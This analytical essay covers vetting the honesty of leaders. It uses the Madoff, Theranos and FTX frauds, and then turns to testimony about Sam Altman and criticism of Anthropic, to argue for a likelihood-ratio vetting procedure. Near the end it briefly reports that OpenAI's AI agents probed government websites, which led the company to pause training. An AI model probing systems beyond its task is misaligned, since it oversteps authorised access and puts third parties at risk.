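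Three of Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues testified that he had directed them to commit crimes and falsify data, according to Fortune (2024). They had pleaded guilty and hoped for lighter sentences, so they had a motive to blame him, but prosecutors could compare their accounts with FTX's software and records. One of them, former Alameda head Caroline Ellison, told the jury that she had prepared seven alternative balance sheets so that Bankman-Fried could choose which to show a lender. The jury convicted him on all seven counts in November 2023. At his sentencing, DL News reported, he still blamed mismanagement and a shortage of ready cash.

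### Letters to the sentencing judges

After Holmes and Bankman-Fried were convicted, their friends and relatives wrote to the judges to ask for leniency. American judges consider a defendant's character when they choose a sentence, so the writers did not need to argue that the juries had been wrong.

| | Holmes | Bankman-Fried |
|---|---|---|
| Letters of support | more than 130 | 29 |
| Defence asked for | 18 months of house arrest | 5¼ to 6½ years in prison |
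| Prosecutors asked for | 15 years | 40 to 50 years |
| Sentence | just over 11 years | 25 years |

The letters supporting Holmes are in a 282-page court filing, *Exhibit A* (2022). One came from Senator Cory Booker, who had met her at a conference dinner. Both were vegan and had nothing to eat, so they shared a bag of almonds, according to ABC30's *Life after Theranos*. Booker asked for a fair and just sentence and wrote that he believed in rehabilitation. His account of the dinner is surely true, but it has no bearing on what Holmes told investors.

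Judge Edward Davila emphasized that none of the letters supporting Elizabeth Holmes condoned lies and manipulation to raise money for a business, Law360 (2022) reported. He could therefore believe everything they said about her kindness and still sentence her to more than the nine years in prison the probation office had suggested. Axios' *Elizabeth Holmes sentenced to 11 years in prison for Theranos fraud* (2022) gives the sentences each side requested.

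Relatives, former employees, doctors and even victims of the fraud wrote letters supporting Bankman-Fried, according to Blockworks' *Bankman-Fried’s legal team argues for leniency, citing philanthropy and character*. Many portrayed him as awkward but well-meaning. Judge Lewis Kaplan, who had heard Bankman-Fried's former colleagues testify about his conduct, concluded that Bankman-Fried had also lied on the witness stand. At the sentencing, Kaplan said he had heard "never a word of remorse for the commission of terrible crimes", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported.

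Bloomberg Law's *SBF's Letters of Support Do Little to Sway Judge at Sentencing* (2024) concluded that the letters appeared to have had little effect. But both judges imposed shorter sentences than prosecutors had requested, and it is hard to know whether the letters contributed.

The letters give vetters a useful sample of what people write about someone a jury has convicted of a huge fraud. Many are warm and detailed, and the writers had little to gain from supporting someone in disgrace. A board that had received the same letters a few years earlier could not have told from them that anything was wrong.

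### How frauds come to light

Documents from the person under suspicion were no more reliable than praise. Madoff's clients received statements that added up to the penny, and Alameda's lenders saw a balance sheet that Bankman-Fried had chosen. Records were far more useful when someone else had produced them or when they became public against the company's wishes.

Insiders expose many ordinary frauds too. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly collects cases its members have investigated, and its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 frauds by people against the organizations they worked for. Tips exposed 43% of these frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). Employees' tips therefore exposed more than a fifth of the frauds. Tips also exposed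 43% of the frauds in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), more than three times the share of the next most common detection method. Customers provided 21% of those tips and vendors 11%.

Background checks before hiring flagged few of these people. According to ASIS International's *Fraud Prevention Background Checks* (2026), 88% of the fraudsters in the 2026 data had passed their checks without any red flags, and employers had hired the other 12% despite a red flag. Only 4% of cases involved someone with an earlier fraud conviction. Among financial advisers, too, most new cases involved people with clean records.

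The ACFE figures cover frauds that somebody detected and a professional examiner investigated, so we can learn little from them about frauds that stay hidden. Most of the cases were also far smaller than Madoff's, with a median loss of $104,000. An employee who suspects a colleague can tell a manager, but one who suspects the chief executive has to find a director or regulator who will listen. The SEC received plenty of tips about Madoff, and George Shultz received one about Theranos, but neither uncovered the fraud.

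### What three failures can and cannot prove

Madoff, Holmes and Bankman-Fried are famous partly because so many impressive people were wrong about them. Honest founders receive the same kinds of endorsements, but people rarely investigate who vouched for them. The three cases therefore cannot show how often an eminent person's endorsement is mistaken.

The Madoff, Theranos and FTX frauds do not show that endorsements from eminent people are useless on average. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 founders are frauds, and that eminent people endorse 60% of the honest founders and 20% of the frauds. They would endorse 570 honest founders and 10 frauds, so an endorsement would raise the chance that a founder is honest from 95% to 98%. But anyone who studied only those 10 frauds would find an eminent supporter in every case and might conclude that endorsements meant nothing.

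Hindsight distorts the warnings in the same way. Plenty of honest founders have fallen out with colleagues who called them liars, but nobody has counted them, so the rates in the Alameda example are guesses. ACFE reports that 84% of fraudsters showed at least one behavioural warning sign, but that figure means little unless we also know how many honest employees show one.

Markopolos's evidence doesn't depend on a sample of honest fund managers, because no manager can trade more options than exist. A clearing house's lack of any record of a manager's trades is similarly strong evidence, because it has few innocent explanations. Vetters should look for such contradictions first, although a leader who abuses power without misstating any figures may not leave one.

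Three cases are also enough to show that many distinguished supporters with much to lose can all be wrong, although powerful people are commonly defended on the grounds that they can't be. Madoff's supporters were wrong about him for at least 16 years. Many of them had also relied on each other, so there were fewer independent judgments than supporters.

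## What colleagues have said about AI company leaders, and what it showed

The word of an AI company leader's colleagues should be better evidence than the word of Madoff's clients, because colleagues work with the leader every day and the clients never saw how Madoff ran his fund. OpenAI is the best-documented case. Its directors, executives and staff took opposite sides over Sam Altman in 2023, and a lawsuit later led several of them to explain themselves under oath, though no court has ruled on Altman's honesty.

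### The staff letter

On 16 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors signed a document dismissing Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. The board announced the next day that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples.

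By the following Monday night, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reversed Altman's dismissal, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman soon returned, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

The support of 97% of OpenAI's staff for its chief executive, Sam Altman, was weaker evidence in his favour than it looked. The letter they signed mainly criticised how the directors had acted. Most of the signers could not judge whether Altman had misled the board, because the board had not told them what he was supposed to have said.

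The signers also had a lot of money at stake. According to Heeter and Clark, in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*, investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy up to $1 billion of shares from employees and other holders, valuing OpenAI at $86 billion. If all of those shares had come from employees, they would have received an average of about $1.3 million each. The investors had not yet sent the money, and Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, called the deal "as good as dead without Altman back". It was back on track as soon as he returned.

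Signing carried little risk because Microsoft had promised a job to anyone who followed Altman. Anyone who refused stood apart from almost every colleague. The signers also did not act independently. Shontell understood that one of OpenAI's investors had helped draft the letter, and text messages released in 2026 show that Altman asked whether it was time to send it to the board.

Suppose staff with these incentives would write such a letter for 80% of trustworthy chief executives and 60% of untrustworthy ones. The letter would then raise a vetter's confidence that a chief executive is trustworthy from 90% to only about 92%. The letter was much better evidence that the staff thought OpenAI needed Altman, which a board should also want to know.

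Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, signed first. She had helped build the case against Altman, though most readers would have assumed that she trusted him. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, describes accounts in which she gave Sutskever screenshots, records of text messages and allegations of mismanagement, which he took to the directors in a 52-page memo. Toner testified that what the two executives said had materially advanced the board's own concerns.

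Toner also testified that Murati "seemed totally uninterested in telling her team" about her part in the decision. Many employees probably signed without knowing that Murati, whose name was at the top of the list, had helped bring about the dismissal. Sutskever signed too, after publicly apologising for his role. The Irish Times reported that staff had increasingly pressured him to change sides.

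Both signatures may have been sincere. Murati later testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", and Sutskever testified that he had signed to save the company (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Someone can believe that a chief executive is not always honest and also that the company will collapse without him. But a vetter who read the letter as a character reference would have counted two of Altman's main accusers among his supporters.

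### The outside review

Altman testified that he had agreed to return only if a new board that "would work with me" replaced the old one, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him. In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents.

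OpenAI announced the results of WilmerHale's review in March 2024. According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that the old board's public statement had accurately described its decision and reasons. The directors had dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development, finances or what the company told investors and customers. They had the authority to dismiss him, but did so without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond. WilmerHale also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

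Each side could find support in these conclusions. The directors may have honestly lost trust in Altman even if his conduct did not require them to dismiss him. The summary does not answer the harder question of whether he had misled them. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted that OpenAI did not publish the full report. Outsiders therefore cannot see which incidents the lawyers examined or what they concluded about each one.

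The review was still better evidence than the staff letter, because the lawyers had read documents and questioned people who disagreed with each other. Its weakness was that the lawyers worked for new directors who had joined as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and a finding that he had lied would have reopened the crisis. When the review ended, the board unanimously expressed confidence in him and gave him back his seat.

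D'Angelo's support was probably the most informative part of that endorsement, because he had voted to dismiss Altman and knew the evidence for doing so. But he had just seen the company come close to losing nearly all its staff, so he may have changed his mind about the consequences of dismissing Altman rather than about Altman's honesty.

### The accusations in Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued Altman, Brockman and the company in 2024, accusing them of betraying its nonprofit mission. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026, and Altman's honesty became one of the main themes. The Standard reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, while questioning Altman, cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who said Altman had misled or lied to others.

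Musk's accusation deserves the least weight. He launched a rival company, xAI (now part of SpaceX), in 2023, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), and he was asking the court to remove Altman. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer produced documents contradicting Musk's testimony. Musk complained that the lawyer's questions were "designed to trick me", according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

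The testimony of Altman's former colleagues is harder to dismiss. The Mendocino Voice reports that four of them, Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley, testified that he had lied to, misled or deceived them. Musk's lawyers could look for critics among many former employees, but Altman had only five fellow directors in November 2023, and three of them were among these witnesses.

Some of their evidence was also older than the lawsuit, so they had not invented it to help Musk. Murati wrote down her complaints about Altman's management in September 2022 and shared them with him. Sutskever spent about a year gathering evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying", according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*.

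But the four accounts are not fully independent, because Murati gave information to Sutskever, who passed his concerns to the other directors. The witnesses also had possible motives for criticising Altman. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats when he returned, and Murati and Sutskever had since founded competing AI companies. However, Sutskever also held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, so he could have lost money if his testimony had harmed the company.

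Murati made the most specific allegation. In a video deposition, she testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviews models before release. When asked whether she understood him to have been telling the truth, she said no (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

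Murati had compared Altman's account with one from Jason Kwon, now OpenAI's chief strategy officer, and found that the two accounts "were not the same thing". She called this a "misalignment" between the two men, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. Altman told the court he disagreed with the four witnesses who called him deceptive. He attributed his dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

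Murati's allegation is about a specific statement, so someone else could confirm or contradict it. But two accounts can differ without anyone lying, for example if Altman misunderstood the lawyers or repeated advice they had since changed. Messages from the time would be better evidence than either person's memory.

The allegation is compatible with WilmerHale's finding that concerns about product safety did not drive the dismissal, because a director could think that a model was safe and still object if the chief executive had made a false statement about its review.

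Molo also questioned Altman about statements that outsiders can compare with records. Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court* reported that at the trial he acknowledged an indirect stake through an investment by Y Combinator, a startup incubator. A senator might have wanted to know about that stake or thought it too remote to matter. Altman's lawyers called Molo's questioning "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations".

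Other documents showed that Altman had billions of dollars invested in companies that did business with OpenAI. He said he had generally stayed out of decisions where he might have a conflict of interest. Taylor, who chairs the board, testified that Altman had been forthright about these conflicts and had sent a note listing them before the board updated its policy. A lawyer can check this testimony against documents, as with Zico Kolter's testimony about delayed models.

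### How witnesses on both sides can be sincere

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, said in testimony about all his direct experiences with Altman, "I feel that he's been honest with me". Achiam still worked at the company, and The American Bazaar's *Musk OpenAI lawsuit federal jury hears of corporate fracture* (2026) reported that he held shares in it worth more than $10 million. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported that safety researchers fired by OpenAI later said their dismissal would make others afraid to raise concerns, while the company defended it as a response to a "breach of trust".

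There is also some reason to think Achiam would speak up. He stood up to Musk over safety at a 2018 staff meeting, and his colleagues gave him a trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety", according to Piedmont Exedra. The incident suggests he does not simply flatter powerful people, though it may have left him with little sympathy for Musk.

Achiam and Murati could both be telling the truth, because they were describing different conversations. Suppose an untrustworthy chief executive seriously misleads 3 in 10 of the people he works with. The other seven can sincerely say that he has always been honest with them. If everyone would say this about a trustworthy chief executive, the statement from one randomly chosen colleague has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, which raises a vetter's confidence that the executive is trustworthy from 90% to 93%.

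Achiam's testimony is even less informative if Murati was right about the problem. She testified that her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Each listener might then find him straightforward, and they would discover the contradiction only if two of them compared what they had heard, as Murati did with Kwon.

Some of the contradictions that colleagues experienced as dishonesty may have come from disorganisation. Murati complained in her 2022 memo about constant pressure to change priorities, and a leader who often changes his mind will say different things to different people without meaning to deceive anyone. Her memo also concerned how Altman managed people, and she described her criticisms at the trial as "completely management related".

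Colleagues can also agree on what a leader said and disagree about whether it was dishonest. When Musk called a $10 billion investment by Microsoft a "bait and switch", Altman texted back, "I agree it feels bad". Altman testified that he was only trying to calm Musk down, according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). Many people would call that tact. Molo, Musk's lawyer, suggested that Altman tells people what they want to hear whether or not it is true.

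The witnesses also knew Altman at different times. Taylor joined the board after the dismissal, so his good experience of Altman does not contradict what Toner and McCauley said about earlier years. Altman may have become more careful, the new directors may be easier to satisfy, or the old ones may have misjudged him. Anyone vetting him would need more detail about particular events to choose between these explanations.

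Altman told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Honest and dishonest people would both say this, so it isn't evidence either way. He also conceded that he had told an occasional lie. That should not count for much against him, since hardly anyone could truthfully deny it.

On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The finding was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed his claims. Goldman (2026) pointed out in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jurors did not rule on the merits, and Musk said he would appeal. OpenAI therefore cannot fairly cite the result as proof of Altman's honesty. Nor can his critics cite Molo's questions as proof that he is dishonest, since the judge had reminded the jury that "lawyers' questions are not evidence". That reminder was useful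 because mock jurors had judged defendants harshly when their character witnesses faced cross-examination.

### Trust in Anthropic's founders

Anthropic has not been through a trial like Musk v. Altman, so outsiders are less likely to know if its founders have sent embarrassing messages or given colleagues conflicting accounts. The smaller number of sworn accusations against them is therefore only weak evidence that they are more honest than Altman.

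Much of the trust in Anthropic's founders comes from their decision to leave OpenAI. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) describes them as leaving because they were so concerned about safety. Giving up a senior job at a promising company is more convincing than a statement of good intentions. But Olson reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was expected to sell shares at a valuation of about $2 trillion, which would make a 1% stake worth $20 billion. The founders' willingness to leave OpenAI is weak evidence of what they would do if putting safety first threatened a fortune of that size.

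The founders' safety proposals can also serve their business. When Dario Amodei called for new AI regulation in September 2026, the technology investor Gavin Baker said Amodei was surely sincere, but that the proposals would be good for Anthropic in the long term. David Sacks, a White House adviser, has repeatedly dismissed such calls as an attempt at "regulatory capture", in which companies shape regulation to protect themselves from competitors. When a proposal serves both safety and profit, a leader's support for it doesn't show which they would put first.

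Oliver Habryka runs the organisation behind the LessWrong forum. In January 2023, two months after FTX collapsed, he wrote to colleagues that Anthropic's plan depended on trusting its leaders, and that he could hardly distinguish their moral character from that of FTX's leaders. Habryka and Pace (2023) published the message in *Shutting down the Lightcone offices*.

Habryka was saying that his impressions of Anthropic's leaders would have been much the same whether or not they could be trusted, which amounts to a likelihood ratio close to 1. He was not accusing them of fraud. Since he had spent years among people who worked on AI safety, his doubt is a reason to be cautious about the confidence of people who know Anthropic's leaders less well. But he wrote soon after a scandal that had shaken many people's faith in their own judgment, and Anthropic now has a longer record.

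Anthropic's employees see more of that record than Habryka could, but many of them own shares in the company. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a new employee promised to arrange their finances so that they could comfortably leave or see their shares lose value, but still acknowledged "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A reader asked why anyone who would judge Claude's character should accept shares at all, when finding further training unsafe could cost them a huge sum. Praise from Anthropic's staff should therefore be discounted in the same way as the letter from OpenAI's staff.

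Outsiders could judge one decision without knowing the founders. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safety measures fell too far behind its models' abilities, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitments to unilateral pauses. Critics thought Anthropic had made a promise while pausing was hypothetical and broken it when pausing might have become expensive.

The usual defence is that a company that pauses alone lets less careful rivals take the lead. Amodei prefers rules for all the leading companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training, though he opposes a general pause. This is a reasonable argument about policy, but it does not fully explain why Anthropic made a promise it would later consider unwise, because it could have foreseen competition at the time.

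Dropping the commitment is also better evidence about whether Anthropic keeps its promises than about whether it is honest, since the company changed its policy openly. Suppose that, under strong competition, 80% of leaders who never meant to keep such a promise would drop it, and 40% of those who did mean to keep it would too. A vetter who was 90% confident that the promise was sincere would then be 82% confident after seeing it dropped. But a leader who might drop a sincere commitment is still a risk to anyone relying on it.

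In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critic of Anthropic asks readers to make nearly the same calculation. The critic lists the company's alleged failings and asks how likely they would be if its leaders were misleading their employees, and how likely if they were truthful. This is the right comparison, but the critic chose which failings to list, and a fair answer would also have to consider the promises Anthropic kept even when doing so hurt the company.

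On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitments. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

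Like the 747 signatures for Altman, the thousand against Anthropic were not all separate judgments. Most of the people who signed against Anthropic probably had no inside knowledge of its leaders, although they did not need it to criticise the company's public decisions. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they were less likely than colleagues at one company to share biases. Their different aims also mean they may have signed for different reasons.

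The phrase "not a safe AI company" is also hard to test. Anthropic's defenders tend to argue that it is safer than its rivals, while its critics argue that it is not safe enough. Both could be right, because Anthropic could be more careful than all its competitors and still be taking risks that no company should take. Neither claim is about whether its founders tell the truth.

### Official assurances and public conduct

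Nvidia, which makes chips for training AI models, relied on an assurance that outsiders cannot check. Jensen Huang resigned as its chief executive in November 2026 after reports linked him to someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset. The board reinstated him on 23 November, less than two weeks after he resigned, and said his return posed no national security risk, citing input from the US government, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). Officials with access to intelligence files may know far more about such a risk than any colleague, so their input could be excellent evidence. But the public does not know what they told the board or how thoroughly they had investigated. President Trump's claim of credit for the reinstatement also makes it harder to tell whether the judgment was about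 security or politics. A Justice Department official later said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, though lawmakers signalled that they would keep investigating, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

Paul Christiano asked people to judge AI developers by verifiable behaviour, not by his decision to join OpenAI's board. In the same statement, he estimated the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He also listed steps a company can take without waiting for its rivals, such as strengthening safeguards, slowing down when necessary and openly sharing evidence about risks.

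Outsiders can apply Christiano's standard to both OpenAI and Anthropic without deciding whether Altman or Amodei is a good person. They can see whether a company has published evidence about its safeguards, and other researchers can look for mistakes in that evidence. But someone has to do the checking, and Olson reports that critics doubt the independence of some AI safety organisations. Many of these organisations employ former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic or accept free use of AI models for their research.

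Public conduct also leaves out much of what matters about a leader. Altman's disputed statement about the deployment safety board was part of a private exchange between two executives, and no outside evaluator testing the model would have found it. The public has Murati's sworn account of that exchange only because a rival sued OpenAI.

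## What vetting of AI leaders and directors should rely on

Directors can question a chief executive's colleagues without a lawsuit, both before the appointment and while the person is in office. No study has followed AI leaders from their vetting to their later conduct, so a procedure for choosing them has to draw on fields with better data. The six-step procedure below starts with documents because an interviewer who already knows the facts is harder to mislead.

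### The record and the money

The vetter begins by checking the candidate's degrees with universities, jobs and dates with former employers, and cases and penalties with courts and regulators. These checks expose invented credentials and proven misconduct, but they miss anything that ended in a private settlement or a quiet resignation, which a candidate with good lawyers can sometimes arrange. A serious finding deserves a lot of weight, but the research on financial advisers showed that a clean record deserves little.

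Next, the candidate lists their investments, debts, paid advisory work and any promised future jobs on a signed form. The vetter compares the form with tax returns, share registers and the company's lists of suppliers and investors. This check detects conflicts of interest and debts that could make someone easy to pressure. It misses a leader who wants power more than money, or who believes that nobody else can be trusted with AI.

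Candidates can hide a stake by holding it through a fund or a relative, so the form should ask explicitly about indirect interests. If it asked only about equity, a candidate could easily leave out a stake like the one Altman held in OpenAI through Y Combinator.

Disclosure forms should largely settle whether a director is independent. A full and accurate form is only slight evidence of honesty, but a significant omission is a reason to investigate further. The forms also encourage candour, because people admit a great deal when they expect someone to check their answers.

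### Commitments and references

The vetter then compares what the candidate promised with what the candidate did. The fairest way is to list every written commitment from a fixed period, perhaps the last five years, before checking which ones the candidate kept. Otherwise admirers and critics will each pick the promises that support their view. The list should include promises to directors, investors, staff and regulators.

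Most kept promises were easy to keep and reveal little, so vetting should focus on promises that became hard to keep. A candidate may have kept such a promise, changed it openly and given reasons, or dropped it and hoped nobody would notice. Checking this record misses promises made in private, and a candidate can game it by promising only vague or easy things. For a chief executive, the record probably deserves more weight than anything except proven misconduct, because keeping commitments when it is hard is part of being trustworthy.

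This is the best point to call the listed references, who can provide facts and leads, such as who else worked on the project, who argued against the candidate, and who left soon afterwards. Their praise is nearly worthless as evidence, as the example of the candidate with 50 acquaintances showed, and the candidate may have told them what to emphasise. But if a listed reference hesitates or contradicts a document, the vetter has something to pursue.

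References the investigator finds independently matter more than those the candidate supplies. The investigator should draw some names at random from old staff lists, particularly people who reported directly to the candidate, and should separately approach senior people who left after a dispute. The random sample shows how the candidate usually behaves. Those who left in conflict may know about the worst behaviour, but they are a selected group, as are the candidate's admirers.

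Investigators should ask everyone they interview the same questions, and the questions should be about specific events. For example, they could ask whether the candidate ever told the interviewee something about a safety test or a budget that the interviewee later found to be false.

Some of the people a vetter asks may not be free to answer. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A vetter whose sources have signed such agreements will hear mostly from those who are happy with the company.

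The candidate's companies should release all former employees from non-disparagement terms for the vetting. Releasing everyone also protects the people who talk, because if the vetter asked the company to release three named people, it would learn whom the vetter wanted to interview.

Interviews like these can uncover deception that left no public record, but only if an interviewee noticed it. Candidates can still influence former staff who hope for a job or an investment. A specific, first-hand account deserves real weight, and much more if a document supports it.

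### The reply and the checks in office

Before deciding, the vetter should put every adverse finding to the candidate in writing and allow time for an answer. OpenAI's directors skipped this step when they dismissed Altman. The answer can show that an accusation is mistaken or malicious. It can also reveal that the candidate is lying, if a document contradicts the answer.

Hearing a candidate's reply will not expose a false explanation that nobody can check, and candidates can prepare with a lawyer. Interviewers should ignore how sincere a candidate seems, since almost nobody can spot lies that way. Vetters should let a reply change their minds only as far as someone else can confirm it. They should also take care not to punish candidates for volunteering mistakes that the vetters had not found.

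The detail in a written finding may reveal who supplied it. An investigator should ask that person's permission before including it, and sometimes has to drop a finding because the candidate could not respond to it without learning who the source was.

After the appointment, the board should repeat the checks about once a year, and whenever a senior person resigns in protest. Like the continuous vetting of people with security clearances, this can detect a change in someone who was trustworthy when they started. Directors can also pick a few important statements the chief executive made to them and check each against the original document or with the person who did the work.

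A leader in office can game later checks more easily than a candidate can game the first round, by promoting admirers and deciding who meets the board. Someone who does not report to the chief executive should therefore choose the interviewees. The later checks deserve at least as much weight as the first round because they cover recent conduct in the job.

The evidence behind these recommendations is uneven:

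| Recommendation | Evidence from other groups | What rests on analogy or judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the record | Past misconduct predicted later misconduct among financial advisers, and past dismissal predicted dismissal among police officers | That AI leaders resemble them |
| Require financial disclosure | Candidates for clearances revealed most known issues themselves | That tracing money, as casino regulators do, would prevent abuse |
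| Compare commitments with conduct | None | The whole step |
| Discount listed praise | Bar examiners learned almost nothing from it | That founders can choose vouchers as easily as lawyers can |
| Interview former colleagues | Colleagues revealed more than friends in clearance investigations | That they would notice a leader deceiving a board |
| Check the candidate's reply | People are poor at spotting lies from manner alone | That a written reply leads to better decisions |
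| Repeat the checks | Some spies began only after their agencies had hired them | How often to repeat the checks, and what to look for |

### An invented nominee

Marta Quill is a fictional computer scientist whom an AI company wants on its safety committee. She used to run a laboratory that tested AI models for clients. The board starts 90% confident that she is trustworthy. All the likelihood ratios in the example are guesses.

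The investigator finds no misconduct in Quill's record, but her financial form omits share options in a firm that sells computing power to the company. Trustworthy candidates also make mistakes on long forms. If 4% of them and 10% of untrustworthy candidates would make such an omission, its likelihood ratio for trustworthiness is 0.4 (4% divided by 10%).

Her record of keeping commitments looks better. She had promised to publish all her test results, and she did so even when the laboratory lost its largest client as a result. The board guesses that half of trustworthy candidates and a quarter of untrustworthy ones could show something similar.

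Quill's three listed references admire her, which doesn't change the board's estimate, but one mentions a deputy who resigned after an argument. The investigator finds the deputy and picks four other former employees at random. All four describe times when Quill gave clients bad news. If their accounts were independent, the combined likelihood ratio might be 5. Because the four worked together and knew the same stories, the board settles on 3.

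The deputy alleges that Quill told a client a safety test was complete when her team had run only two-thirds of it. The board thinks 12% of untrustworthy candidates and 2% of trustworthy ones would face an accusation like this, so it divides the odds that Quill is trustworthy by 6.

Quill replies that the supplier had told her the options had lapsed, and the supplier confirms that it told her this by mistake. She also says she told the client by phone that the test was unfinished. The client's notes of the call mention unfinished work but not how much. The board now treats the omission as almost harmless, with a ratio of 0.8 instead of 0.4, and divides the odds by 4 instead of 6 for the deputy's account. Together, the changes triple the odds.

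| Step | Finding | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | No misconduct | 1.04 | 90% |
| Finances | Undeclared share options | 0.4 | 79% |
| Commitments | Kept a costly promise | 2 | 88% |
| Listed references | Praise, and one useful lead | 1 | 88% |
| Random former staff | Four accounts of honest reporting | 3 | 96% |
| Former deputy | Alleged false statement about a test | 1/6 | 79% |
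| Reply | Options explained, test partly explained | 3 | 92% |

The board ends up only slightly more confident than it began, but it now knows what to guard against. It could appoint Quill for a year and have the testing staff send their full results to every committee member, so that nobody has to rely on her summary.

The final figure depends heavily on the starting point. A board that began at 80% would have ended at 83%. If directors disagree about the ratios, they should calculate the result with each set, because a decision that changes with small differences in the ratios needs more investigation.

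### Why a chief executive needs a higher standard

How confident a board should be depends on what an untrustworthy person could do in the post. Let B be the benefit of appointing a trustworthy candidate instead of continuing the search, and H the harm an untrustworthy one would do. Appointing the candidate is worthwhile if the probability that they are trustworthy is greater than:

H / (H + B)

Suppose an untrustworthy member of a safety committee would do five times as much harm as a trustworthy one would do good. The board then needs to be 83% confident that a candidate is trustworthy, and Quill passes at 92%. If the ratio for a chief executive is 30 to 1, the board needs to be 97% confident, so the same evidence is not enough.

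The board may find no candidate who reaches 97%, and a company cannot go without a chief executive for long. The board can lower the required confidence by reducing the harm the chief executive could do, for instance by giving someone else the power to stop a release. If that halves the ratio to 15 to 1, the required confidence falls to 94%.

The two posts also call for different evidence. An honest director who never challenges anyone can let a dishonest chief executive do as they please, so a vetter should look for a time when a prospective director opposed someone powerful despite having something to lose. For a chief executive, the most relevant evidence is how they treated the people who could stop them, which former directors know about, and how they treated the people who brought them bad news, which former deputies know about.

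### Whether oversight can make character irrelevant

Some critics think debates about leaders' character focus on the wrong problem. Freese (2026), in *Safety Cannot Depend on CEO Character*, points out that nobody relies on a chief executive caring about salmonella to keep food safe. A responsible leader can leave, change their mind or give in to investors, so the safeguards should work whoever is in charge. This argument is stronger because honesty is hard to predict. If even careful vetting raises a board's confidence in a candidate's honesty only from 90% to 92%, the board should want a company that can survive a bad appointment.

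But oversight also depends on people. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it, but he was back within days. Somebody has to choose the overseers, and the chief executive strongly influences what they hear. Even in aviation, another of Freese's examples, American rules require applicants for an airline pilot's certificate to be of good moral character.

Leaders rely most on their own judgment in a crisis, because nobody has written a rule for the situation. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after its AI agents had probed government websites. Three days later, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), it announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. Both decisions were voluntary, and other leaders might have decided differently.

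A rough calculation suggests that companies need both better vetting and better oversight. If 10% of chief executives are untrustworthy and oversight fails to stop 60% of those from doing serious harm, the risk that a chief executive does serious harm is 6%. Vetting that reduced the untrustworthy share to 7% would cut the risk to 4.2%. Oversight that failed only 30% of the time would cut it to 3%. Doing both would cut it to 2.1%.

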